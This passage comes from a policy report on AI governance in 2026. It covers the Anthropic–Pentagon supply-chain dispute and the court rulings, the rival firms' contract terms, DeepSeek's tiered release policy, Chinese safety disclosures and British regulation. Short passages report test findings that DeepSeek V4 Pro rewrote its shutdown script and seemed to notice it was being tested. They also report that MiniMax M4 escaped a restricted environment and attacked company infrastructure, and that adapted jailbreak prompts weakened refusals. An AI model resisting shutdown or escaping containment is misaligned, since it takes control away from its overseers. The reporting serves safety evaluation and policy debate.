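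Officials did not behave as if they feared sabotage. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun using it.

### Why the courts disagreed

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and challenges under them go to different courts. Anthropic therefore sued twice on 9 March.

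In California, Lin suspended the government's measures against Anthropic on 26 March and ruled for the company on almost every claim on 27 August. The statute before her concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, and she found that Anthropic did not fit the definition. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech, and that it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Much of her evidence came from officials' own statements. Hegseth had denounced Anthropic's "arrogance", and Michael's memorandum justifying the designation complained about the company's conduct in the press.

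The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. Its ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), concerns a 2018 law on the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system. The majority read "manipulate" as meaning little more than control, with no need for a hostile motive. According to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, the judges held that Anthropic's conduct mattered, not its reasons.

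Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the law for saboteurs who use deception. She pointed out that on the majority's reading, a contractor counts as a risk if it is willing and able to enforce a term that the Pentagon finds too restrictive. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that Congress's statements about the law also point to threats other than those the majority had in mind.

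The difference between "an adversary" and "any person" partly explains why the courts disagreed, but they also differed over the government's motive. The appeals majority, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it. The Pentagon acted only when the company rejected the contract clause. Lin noted that the two limits had also existed for years without trouble, and that nobody mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. The dates fit both accounts, because Amodei rejected the clause and criticised the government's demand in the same public statement.

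The judges also gave different weight to two incidents. The appeals majority said that Claude's restrictions had stopped government users from completing tasks, and that a dispute over a military operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as needed. According to Lin, one set of refusals occurred because a health agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The dispute over the operation began when an Anthropic executive made a remark to a software supplier. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the operation. On these facts, neither incident looks like evidence of a plan to interfere.

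On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

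A complete victory would make Anthropic eligible to sell to the Pentagon again, but it would not bring back the two limits. Lin herself wrote that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic.

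According to OpenAI's published account, the agreement allows the Pentagon to use the company's models for all lawful purposes. OpenAI also says it will not support mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, limits that Anthropic could not obtain, but its clause on weapons applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control. The Pentagon writes its own policy, so it could loosen the clause without asking OpenAI. Amodei, who had just lost the business to OpenAI, called its safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked in March. He was hardly neutral, but he was right that the clause largely lets the Pentagon decide what it means.

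Axios reported that Elon Musk's xAI accepted the lawful-use standard for classified work a few days before OpenAI's deal. Google already had a Pentagon agreement the same size as Anthropic's, and Hegseth's January order covers any new agreement.

Google and OpenAI once published stricter rules. Google's 2018 AI principles ruled out weapons and surveillance that violates international norms, but the company removed that pledge in February 2025. OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when it adopted a narrower ban on developing weapons or harming people. Both companies changed their rules before the Pentagon began threatening anyone, so commercial interest and a changing view of defence work probably explain the changes better than pressure does.

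Some employees of OpenAI and Google disagree with their companies. A group of them, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court.

### The June 2026 memorandum

Trump turned the dispute with Anthropic into a general rule on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires the heads of defence and intelligence agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the administration's policies on military AI. The rule also covers subcontractors. The Pentagon had reaffirmed Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk that same week, according to *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026).

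One of those policies is that no company may be able to disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, or to change it substantially without the government's approval. Anthropic's limits would arguably pass this test, because a written prohibition does not give a company the ability to switch anything off. But another policy is to remove "unnecessary barriers" to using AI quickly, and an official could easily count a prohibition as one. The memorandum does not define how many refusals make a pattern, which gives companies a reason to avoid even one.

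Agencies may grant exceptions for up to a year when they need a particular supplier, and must report each exception to two of the president's advisers. A company whose model was much better than its rivals' might therefore keep both its limits and its contract for a while. Trump also told agencies to bring in the most advanced models from several suppliers, which would make exceptions harder to justify.

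The memorandum forbids unlawful surveillance and requires agencies to respect the Constitution. This does not answer Amodei's objection, since he thinks the law itself allows too much.

Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapon systems. The existing directive required weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but did not ban autonomous weapons. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) warned that the update could radically change the American approach to AI in war. The update could also change what OpenAI's contract forbids.

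### What Washington told other governments

Tanner and colleagues note that UN Secretary-General António Guterres renewed his call for controls on autonomous weapons in July 2026. By then, governments had been discussing the subject in Geneva for 13 years. On 21 November they agreed to start developing international rules and gave experts two years to draft a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). They left open whether the rules would be binding. The United States had proposed five years of work leading to a non-binding agreement.

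The United States has also become less willing to sign statements at the international conferences on responsible military AI. Under Biden, it launched its own political declaration at the first conference, in The Hague in 2023, and endorsed a non-binding blueprint in Seoul the following year. In February 2026, it declined to join about 35 countries in signing a declaration in A Coruña, Spain, Reuters reported. China also declined. Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum less than three weeks later.

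On 20 November, after Trump and Xi had met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that month to keep humans involved in military AI decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later in the interview, he said more narrowly that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved.

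Bessent's two versions would restrict autonomous weapons to very different degrees. If humans must take part in every military decision, an autonomous weapon could not choose its own targets, and the understanding would cover nearly everything in Anthropic's limit on weapons. If a human only has to approve the start of a major operation, a general could order an attack and leave thousands of drones to decide whom to kill, which Anthropic's terms would forbid. Bessent said "major" both times he described what the two sides would not allow, so the narrower reading is safer for anyone relying on his account.

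| | Anthropic's limits | Trump–Xi understanding, as Bessent described it |
|---|---|---|
| Launching a major operation | No separate rule | A human must take part |
| A weapon that selects and attacks targets alone | Forbidden | Unclear |
| Mass surveillance | Forbidden against Americans | Not mentioned |
| AI systems covered | Anthropic's own | Those of both militaries |

The understanding is broader than Anthropic's limits in that it applies to both militaries and every company's models. Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Bessent's version would extend that idea to conventional war. But "involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to pressing a button when a machine recommends it.

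Trump was willing to tell Xi that humans would stay involved, but not to let an American company require the same thing as a condition of sale. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because both leave the president free to decide what the restriction means and when to drop it, as do his remarks on guardrails. But Xi would have more reason to believe the promise if the Pentagon had also accepted it in contracts that a supplier could enforce in court.

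### Could a usage policy work as arms control?

The Anthropic case suggests that a developer's usage policy is a poor substitute for a government ban on autonomous weapons when only one company refuses to supply models for them, because the military may still be able to get a model from another company.

A rival can take over the work, as OpenAI did almost at once, on terms that were easier for the Pentagon to accept. But replacing a model takes time. Trump gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude, and the government's interest in Mythos shows that it still wanted the best model available. A developer with a clear lead has some bargaining power until a competitor catches up. If all the leading American developers refused the same use, the Pentagon would have to build its own model, use a weaker one or force a company to cooperate.

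A company is also unlikely to find out whether a military customer is following its terms. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, and when one of its executives asked about a particular operation, Michael cited the question as a reason to distrust the company. Foreign governments know even less. Fox News reported that the US military confirmed using advanced AI tools in the conflict with Iran and said that humans made the final decisions, but outsiders cannot check this from a company's published terms.

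The state can also override a refusal. Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic and then chose to exclude it, which removed both Claude and the company's limits from the Pentagon's systems. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026. Its refusal despite that risk is good evidence that it meant what it said, but the potential loss also gives other developers a strong reason not to follow its example.

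Even a limit that survived all this would give a foreign government only partial protection. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance protects only Americans, and its terms expressly allowed analysis of foreign intelligence. The company objected to autonomous weapons largely because Claude was not reliable enough, so it might reasonably drop the objection once a later model was reliable. Anthropic's terms also placed no limits on China's military, whereas a treaty would normally bind both sides.

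A developer could try to enforce its limits by training its models to refuse forbidden military tasks, so that the limits would work even on a classified network. Other governments would have more reason to trust such limits than a clause in a contract. But the D.C. Circuit accepted that this kind of control over a model is a security risk, and Trump has told agencies not to leave it in a company's hands.

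## Do Chinese developers promise what Beijing promotes abroad?

Chinese developers promise only part of what Beijing promotes abroad. Both the developers and Beijing want humans to keep control of AI, and neither has offered to slow its development. But Beijing mostly proposes institutions that governments should build together, while the companies' promises are about how they test and release their own models. Until recently those promises were vague. In December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy under which it may withhold the weights of its most dangerous models, although Chinese officials had praised the company for sharing its model weights.

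### Beijing's proposals

In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government supported talks within the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI, and called for AI to remain under human control. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down Frontier* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Xi Jinping urged the UN in 2026 to take a leading role in regulation. Xi also asked for human control of AI at his talks with Trump in Shenzhen that year.

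China has also founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it will host. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement on the organisation, about 15 percent of the UN's membership. Chinese officials can present it as a help to the UN, but it could also become a rival forum where China has more influence than it has at the UN.

Beijing has agreed to narrower measures with the United States. After Xi and Trump met in Washington in September, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI risks and a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents. Kanchwala reports that the status of both is unclear, and that Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting in Shenzhen.

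Beijing does not want an AI slowdown designed in America. The foreign ministry answered Amodei's September essay with a warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). The commerce ministry was also hostile. Lian Jye Su of the research group Omdia described AI as a "core sovereignty capability" that Beijing would not jeopardise after years of catching up.

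Yet that same month China published the third edition of its AI safety governance framework, which covers autonomous agents, cybersecurity threats from frontier models and recursive self-improvement, which was one of Amodei's two reasons for wanting to slow down. The researcher Gabriel Wagner sees more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people might assume. He is probably right about the dangers, but Amodei and Beijing disagree about the remedy, and Amodei's wish to keep advanced chips out of China makes it hard for Beijing to treat his plan as a safety proposal.

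### Seoul and the December 2024 pledge

Zhipu, also called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments at the summit in May 2024, although the organisers had approached other Chinese developers beforehand, according to Singer. China itself did not sign the governments' Seoul Declaration that week. MiniMax and 01.ai signed the commitments in February 2025. DeepSeek is not among the 20 signatories.

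In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Zhipu and DeepSeek, signed the domestic pledge, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. They promised to attack their own models to find severe threats (red-teaming), to be open about what the models can and cannot do, and to set up internal structures responsible for safety. Their promises on the security of data and critical infrastructure went further than those of the Seoul signatories. They also included a line on safety measures for open-source projects, in which Chinese companies are especially strong.

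The December pledge left out the risk thresholds at the centre of the Seoul text, so a company could keep the pledge without ever deciding which test result would stop a release. Singer suggests that such thresholds looked too restrictive when the government wanted to show that it was embracing AI after its pandemic-era crackdown on technology companies.

The pledge also had a different audience. The China Academy for Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, announced it, and the AI Industry Alliance, which the same ministry guides, led the effort. Singer notes that China often launches a domestic version of an idea before it accepts an international one. For example, it issued its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration. In January 2025 he hoped that more Chinese companies would join the Seoul commitments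 in time for the Paris summit, and two did.

Researchers then supplied the missing red lines. In July 2025 Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It distinguishes red lines, which mark intolerable risk, from yellow lines, which give early warning. A model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a more controlled release. If it crosses a red line, its developer should suspend deployment, development or both. The framework is not binding, but it gave Chinese companies a domestic text to draw on, and DeepSeek has taken some of its own categories from the second version.

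### How DeepSeek decides what to release

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on "systemic risk" on 3 December 2026. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation such as large-scale deception, and loss of control, which includes models that copy or improve themselves. The European Commission's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lists nearly the same four areas but adds radiological and nuclear risks. DeepSeek may therefore have had European regulators in mind as well as Chinese ones.

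DeepSeek assesses a model separately in each area, so a model that is mediocre overall can still face restrictions because it is good at hacking. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) lists three questions that the company's testers ask in order: what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards can reduce the resulting risk to an acceptable level. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) explains that the second question matters because it distinguishes a model that could deceive people but shows no inclination to from one that does deceive them.

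The answer to the third question depends on how DeepSeek releases the model. When people use a model through the company's website or API, DeepSeek can filter their requests on its own servers, but those filters do not come with a downloaded model. DeepSeek therefore approves hosted and open-weight releases separately, and it turns the filters off when it tests each candidate for open-weight release.

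It then places the model in one of three tiers by comparing it with two sets of other companies' models, one of open-weight models and one of frontier models, which are mostly closed.

| Tier | How the model compares in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above that model, but below the frontier | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, tests without filters and the ethics committee's approval |
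| L3 | At or above the frontier | A red-line analysis showing a margin of safety, which DeepSeek records internally, and the committee's approval |

In a red-line analysis, DeepSeek judges how close the remaining risk is to a level it would not accept. In its risk estimates, it records how severe and likely a harm is, how uncertain the estimate is and why, and how much the model adds to existing danger, alone and together with other models. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek will not go ahead. It can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous capabilities, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

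For L2 models, DeepSeek considers releasing in stages and gives priority to safeguards that still work after release. Few safeguards do. The company can filter dangerous material out of the training data and train the model to refuse some requests. It can also put conditions in the licence, but criminals will ignore them. After release it watches for public reports of problems, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

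DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from the management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) adds that the company may invite outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek also keeps its testers organisationally separate from the people who manage releases. That is a sensible protection, but DeepSeek's own staff still make the final decision, and some of them work in teams that benefit when a product ships.

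DeepSeek promises to publish a model card with every general-purpose model, summarising the test results, including any from external testers, and giving its reasons for the release. But ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) points out that the policy relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and that DeepSeek has not committed to publishing its full analyses of safety margins. If it released an L3 model, a foreign official would know that the company had found the margin large enough, but perhaps not how large it was.

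The tiers restrict what DeepSeek releases, not what it trains. In the weeks before, OpenAI had announced that it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, according to 刘. DeepSeek made no comparable promise to slow its training. Controlling releases may be enough to prevent misuse by outsiders. But a model could escape human control inside the company, before any committee has considered releasing it.

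### A threshold that rivals can raise

DeepSeek's tiers depend on what other companies have released, so the same model can move to a lower tier without becoming safer. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 60 on a test of hacking ability, the frontier is at 80, and DeepSeek's new model scores 70. The new model is in L2. If a rival then releases an open-weight model that scores 75, DeepSeek's model drops to L1, and the company can release it without a red-line analysis or the committee's approval.

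There is a reasonable argument for this. Once a more capable model is freely available, an attacker gains little from a weaker one, so withholding the weaker one would hurt DeepSeek's customers for almost no benefit. DeepSeek also argues that open weights help defenders, who can run the models on their own machines. OpenAI accepted a version of the first argument in 2025, when it said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

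The argument fails if the rival's model was too dangerous to release. DeepSeek could then release a model that crosses its own red line without knowing it, because its policy does not require the analysis that would reveal this for L1 models. An additional model also gives attackers another option, which may be cheaper to run or easier to jailbreak. DeepSeek's risk estimates are supposed to include such cumulative effects, but its policy would be stronger if it applied the red lines to all three tiers.

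The comparison can also make the policy stricter. If American companies stopped releasing more capable models, the frontier would stop advancing and DeepSeek's next models would reach L3 sooner. DeepSeek might then withhold more weights, even though it has not agreed to slow down.

### What the tests of Chinese models found

Concordia AI tested the August 2026 version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro model and published the results a week before the policy appeared. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the work. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), the two agreed on the fee in advance, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. Concordia used only the ordinary programming interface, so its testers could not examine the model's internal workings or how DeepSeek had trained it.

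The model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight and closed models in all the areas tested. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It did better than human experts or other human baselines on some biology benchmarks, and it might help people without the necessary knowledge troubleshoot laboratory work. It was less capable of covert manipulation than its predecessor.

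The safeguards were weaker than that ranking might suggest. When attackers adapted their prompts to get around the model's refusals, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. External filters raised the scores by 18 to 47 points, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filters.

Concordia also tested whether the model would let people switch it off. Without filters, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40 percent of the relevant cases, compared with 12 percent with filters. The model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, which Concordia warns could distort the results.

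By DeepSeek's later criteria, the model would probably have been in L1 for every area, since it trailed the strongest open-weight model in all of them. Under the policy, DeepSeek could then have released it without the committee's approval, despite the shutdown results. Because the tiers are based on comparison with other models, a model that behaves badly can still be placed in a low tier.

Concordia's independence is open to question because DeepSeek is its client and uses categories from a framework that Concordia helped write. But the shutdown results embarrassed DeepSeek, which suggests that the terms protecting Concordia worked. Another tester, Fangcun AI, had already criticised DeepSeek, and Reuters covered its findings in October in *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026).

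Zhipu has made the more demanding promise by signing the Seoul commitments. But in September, Anthropic reported that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 model had weak safeguards and that users could easily get harmful content from it, according to Ahmed (2026), in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and wants tighter restrictions on Chinese AI, so the report would carry more weight if a neutral tester reproduced its findings.

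### How few results the companies publish

Most Chinese models come with no published safety results at all. SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) gives the figures:

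- For 813 models, the researchers found no safety disclosure of any kind.
- For 31 models, or 3.6 percent, they found a published result that they could match to that particular model.
- For nine of those 31, the result was available at or before launch.

The count covers only published tests, and the companies may have run others privately. It also goes back to 2021, three years before any of them signed a pledge. The 857 releases from nine companies average 95 each, so they must include many minor versions that nobody would expect to be dangerous. A count of the most capable models released since December 2024 would be a fairer test of the pledges. The sample also contains only Chinese companies, so it does not show whether American ones do better.

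Even so, nine results at launch is a small number for an industry that promised transparency about its frontier models. The December 2024 signatories did not promise to publish every test, so few have clearly broken their commitments. But a foreign government that wants to know how dangerous a Chinese model is will usually have to test it itself, which it can do because so many Chinese developers release their models' weights.

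### What Chinese law already requires

A company might promise little because the law already covers the matter. China does not yet have a comprehensive AI law, although Beijing confirmed in May 2026 that it was speeding up work on one. It does have separate rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, and it has kept a register of algorithms since 2022. Under the generative AI rules, in force since August 2023, a company offering the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment. Regulators may therefore have seen test results for some of the models that SemiAnalysis counted as having none.

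Most of these rules, however, were about content. The News International reports that Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, believes regulators shifted their focus in 2026 from what AI says to what it does. By complying with the older rules, a company could have shown that its chatbot would not insult the Communist Party, but not whether it would help someone make a pathogen.

DeepSeek's ethics committee is one promise that overlaps with the law. MIIT's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, a draft rule from the industry ministry and other agencies, would require companies that create AI models to set up or hire an ethics review committee. The committee would have to confirm that the technology does not endanger lives or undermine the social order led by the Party. Beijing issued the final trial version in April 2026, eight months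 before DeepSeek disclosed its committee, so DeepSeek probably needed a similar body anyway. The three tiers and the committee's power to stop the release of weights appear to be voluntary.

The government's safety governance framework falls between law and advice. The first edition, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), came from the national committee for cybersecurity standards and set out principles and guidelines that applied mainly to the private sector. The third edition's treatment of self-improving AI therefore shows companies what worries the government, but it is weaker evidence that the government would punish a company for ignoring it.

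Chinese law therefore explains the companies' lack of pledges about content and registration, which the state already supervises closely, but not why they said so little about catastrophic misuse and loss of control, where fewer binding rules applied.

Su argues that Beijing's central authority over infrastructure and business might help it respond to an AI disaster better than Washington could. Wang doubts that either government is ready for a real loss of control. Su's point applies best to hosted services, because an official can order a company to shut them down, whereas copies of open weights would still be on computers all over the world.

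### Advisers who oppose a slowdown

On 2 December 2026, the day before DeepSeek published its policy, senior Chinese experts at a forum at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology rejected the American calls for a slowdown. Gao Wen, who directs the government-backed Peng Cheng Laboratory and sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount". He argued that regulators should not hold back progress over any single worry, and that if they restricted anything, it should be systems that could exceed the limits of their design or rewrite their own goals.

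Gong Ke, who heads an institute for AI development strategies, thought evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. He said civil aviation still innovates under strict safety rules, and that AI is likewise something people build and can engineer. He also wanted mandatory incident reporting, and proposed that China and the United States agree on what counts as an AI accident so that their notification mechanism could start working.

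The aviation comparison supports Gong's case for incident reports, but it fits a slowdown better than he suggests. Airlines cannot carry passengers in a new aircraft until a regulator has certified it, and manufacturers accept long delays as a result. Amodei's version of pacing is similar and also relies on outside checks.

Kanchwala reports that the moderator, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, warned that developers might not see beforehand that a model was about to pass its limits, so Gao's proposal to restrict only systems that can rewrite their goals could take effect too late. DeepSeek's red lines have the same problem, because the company has to detect a dangerous ability before it can decide to withhold the model.

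None of the three was announcing government policy. Gao's seat on a state committee gives him access to officials, and his priorities match those of the latest Five-Year Plan, which makes the use of AI one of China's main development strategies. Local governments support AI businesses with funding and cheaper rent. An adviser in his position would be unlikely to oppose a slowdown so bluntly if the government had decided on one, so his remarks are good evidence that it has not. They are weaker evidence of what Beijing would accept in negotiations, because advisers often defend a position in public that their government later trades away. All three also supported cooperation with Washington on safety.

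### Can a Chinese company take its own position?

The state visibly influences Chinese developers. In early 2025 Premier Li Qiang invited DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to comment on the draft of the government's annual work report, and the government announced an $8.2 billion AI investment fund. Cao (2025) reported in *Guardrails needed for AI growth* that a spokesman for the national legislature praised companies such as DeepSeek that March for an "innovative, open and sharing approach". A company that depends on such favour has reason not to promise anything the government dislikes.

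Industry pledges can also be an early stage of regulation. Singer says that working groups of the AI Industry Alliance drafted a self-discipline pledge in 2019 and 2020, which later formed a basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If the December 2024 pledge followed this pattern, it was partly a way for the ministry to test requirements before making them compulsory. That would make the signatories less independent and their promises more reliable, because the state might eventually enforce them.

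There is also evidence that the developers act independently of the government. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments even though its government did not sign the Seoul Declaration and the other Chinese developers did not sign the commitments. If the ministry had dictated the companies' answers, it would be odd for only one to accept. The companies may have made their own decisions within limits the government left unstated. DeepSeek's policy also goes beyond the ministry-sponsored pledge by including red lines and a procedure for withholding weights.

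But the state did not object to DeepSeek's caution. The Communist Party-controlled newspaper *Global Times* presented the new restrictions at DeepSeek and MiniMax as a sign of Chinese companies' sense of responsibility (Ma, 2026, *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*). DeepSeek may have guessed correctly what Beijing would soon want. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a government that alternates between control and growth, depending on how strong it thinks China's technology and economy are. When Beijing feels behind, as it did in 2024, a company that proposes red lines goes against the government's priorities. The same proposal was safer to make by late 2026, because Chinese models were closer to the frontier and officials were writing about self-improving AI.

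No Chinese developer is known to have resisted its government in public as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. The companies may agree with Beijing, or they may settle disagreements privately because a public fight would be ruinous. A foreign government cannot easily tell which, so it can trust a Chinese company's promise only as long as the promise suits Beijing. Zhipu's signature in Seoul shows only that Beijing once tolerated a company going further than the government itself did.

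MiniMax's latest model, M4, suggests why other countries might value independence. In tests, it broke modern cryptographic schemes with no publicly reported breaks, and it attacked the company's own infrastructure after escaping from a restricted test environment. MiniMax, a signatory of the Seoul commitments, kept some of the model's capabilities out of the public release. Ma reports that the company will offer them separately to a limited set of approved research institutions, all in China.

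## How do companies and governments compare in Britain and France?

British ministers want international safety rules for AI, but they have rejected calls for a domestic law on frontier models, largely because they fear losing access to American models. Britain's leading developer, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company, so the British government has little say over what it releases. In France, the government and the leading developer, Mistral AI, have both argued for light rules on companies that build models. Mistral came last in a 2026 safety ranking of nine developers.

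### Britain's refusal in Paris

In 2023, Britain held the first AI safety summit and set up a government institute to test frontier models. In 2024, it helped organise the Seoul commitments. The Labour Party then promised in its manifesto for that year's election to introduce "binding regulation" of the few companies developing the most powerful models, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Seven months after Labour won, its government refused to sign the Paris declaration.

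The British government objected to the declaration over global governance and national security, but the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that ministers agreed with much of it and signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit. A Downing Street spokesman said the declaration did not reflect British policy on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*.

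The declaration said little about safety. Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, wrote in the Taipei Times that its 799 words were mostly about economic opportunity, whereas the earlier summits had obtained specific testing commitments from companies. She found the British objection more sensible than the American one. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, said it was hard to pinpoint what the British government disagreed with. If the government wanted a stronger text, it could have signed this one and published its reservations.

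Downing Street denied that it was following the Trump administration, but TIME mentions a report from the same month that Britain had delayed its plans to regulate AI to align itself better with Washington. UKAI, a trade body, cautiously welcomed Britain's refusal and wanted the country to keep its opportunities to work with American partners. The concern about security was probably real, because Britain had emphasised the subject since Bletchley, but the wish for good relations with Trump probably made refusing easier.

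### What Britain wants in 2026

On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that countries must urgently agree to keep humans in control of AI. He feared that AI systems might soon improve themselves with little or no human involvement. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails that he wants other countries to accept:

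- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham hopes to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. The G20 suits this purpose better than the G7 because it includes both China and the United States. Britain's AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, will publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

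The British government is now closer to the American companies than to the American government on international rules, because the guardrails include the incident reports that Altman asked for and the outside checks that Amodei wants. The American government objects to new global institutions, but Burnham has some room to negotiate because a compact between governments would not have to create one.

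Burnham's government is much less sure about rules at home. In July 2025 a minister wrote, in answer to a House of Lords question about the Paris summit, that the government still intended to legislate on AI (Twycross, 2025). But the King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's programme for the year, contained no AI bill. That September, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026).

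Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go. Four days later, the minister for AI promised in a speech to "legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan (2026), *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). He also warned that no country could deal with the problem alone, because anyone can download increasingly capable open models.

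On 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave the clearest answer so far. He told the BBC that Britain could lose access to the most advanced models if it passed a law to slow or regulate frontier AI. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also opposed legally requiring independent testing before release. The head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had just called for such testing to become the norm.

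### The price of voluntary access

The AI Security Institute has more than a hundred technical experts and some of the best public evidence on what frontier models can do. For example, Narayan's *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) cites the institute's finding that the length of the hacking tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. But the institute sees new models early only because companies let it. Officials fear that a new regulator could end this arrangement, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cites.

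MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee think the arrangement is too weak. Their report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to a model, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. They found ten gaps in British rules. No law lets the government demand access to a model, require incident reports or stop a dangerous release. The committee's recommendations include a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, and it began collecting evidence for a global convention on AI safety in 2027.

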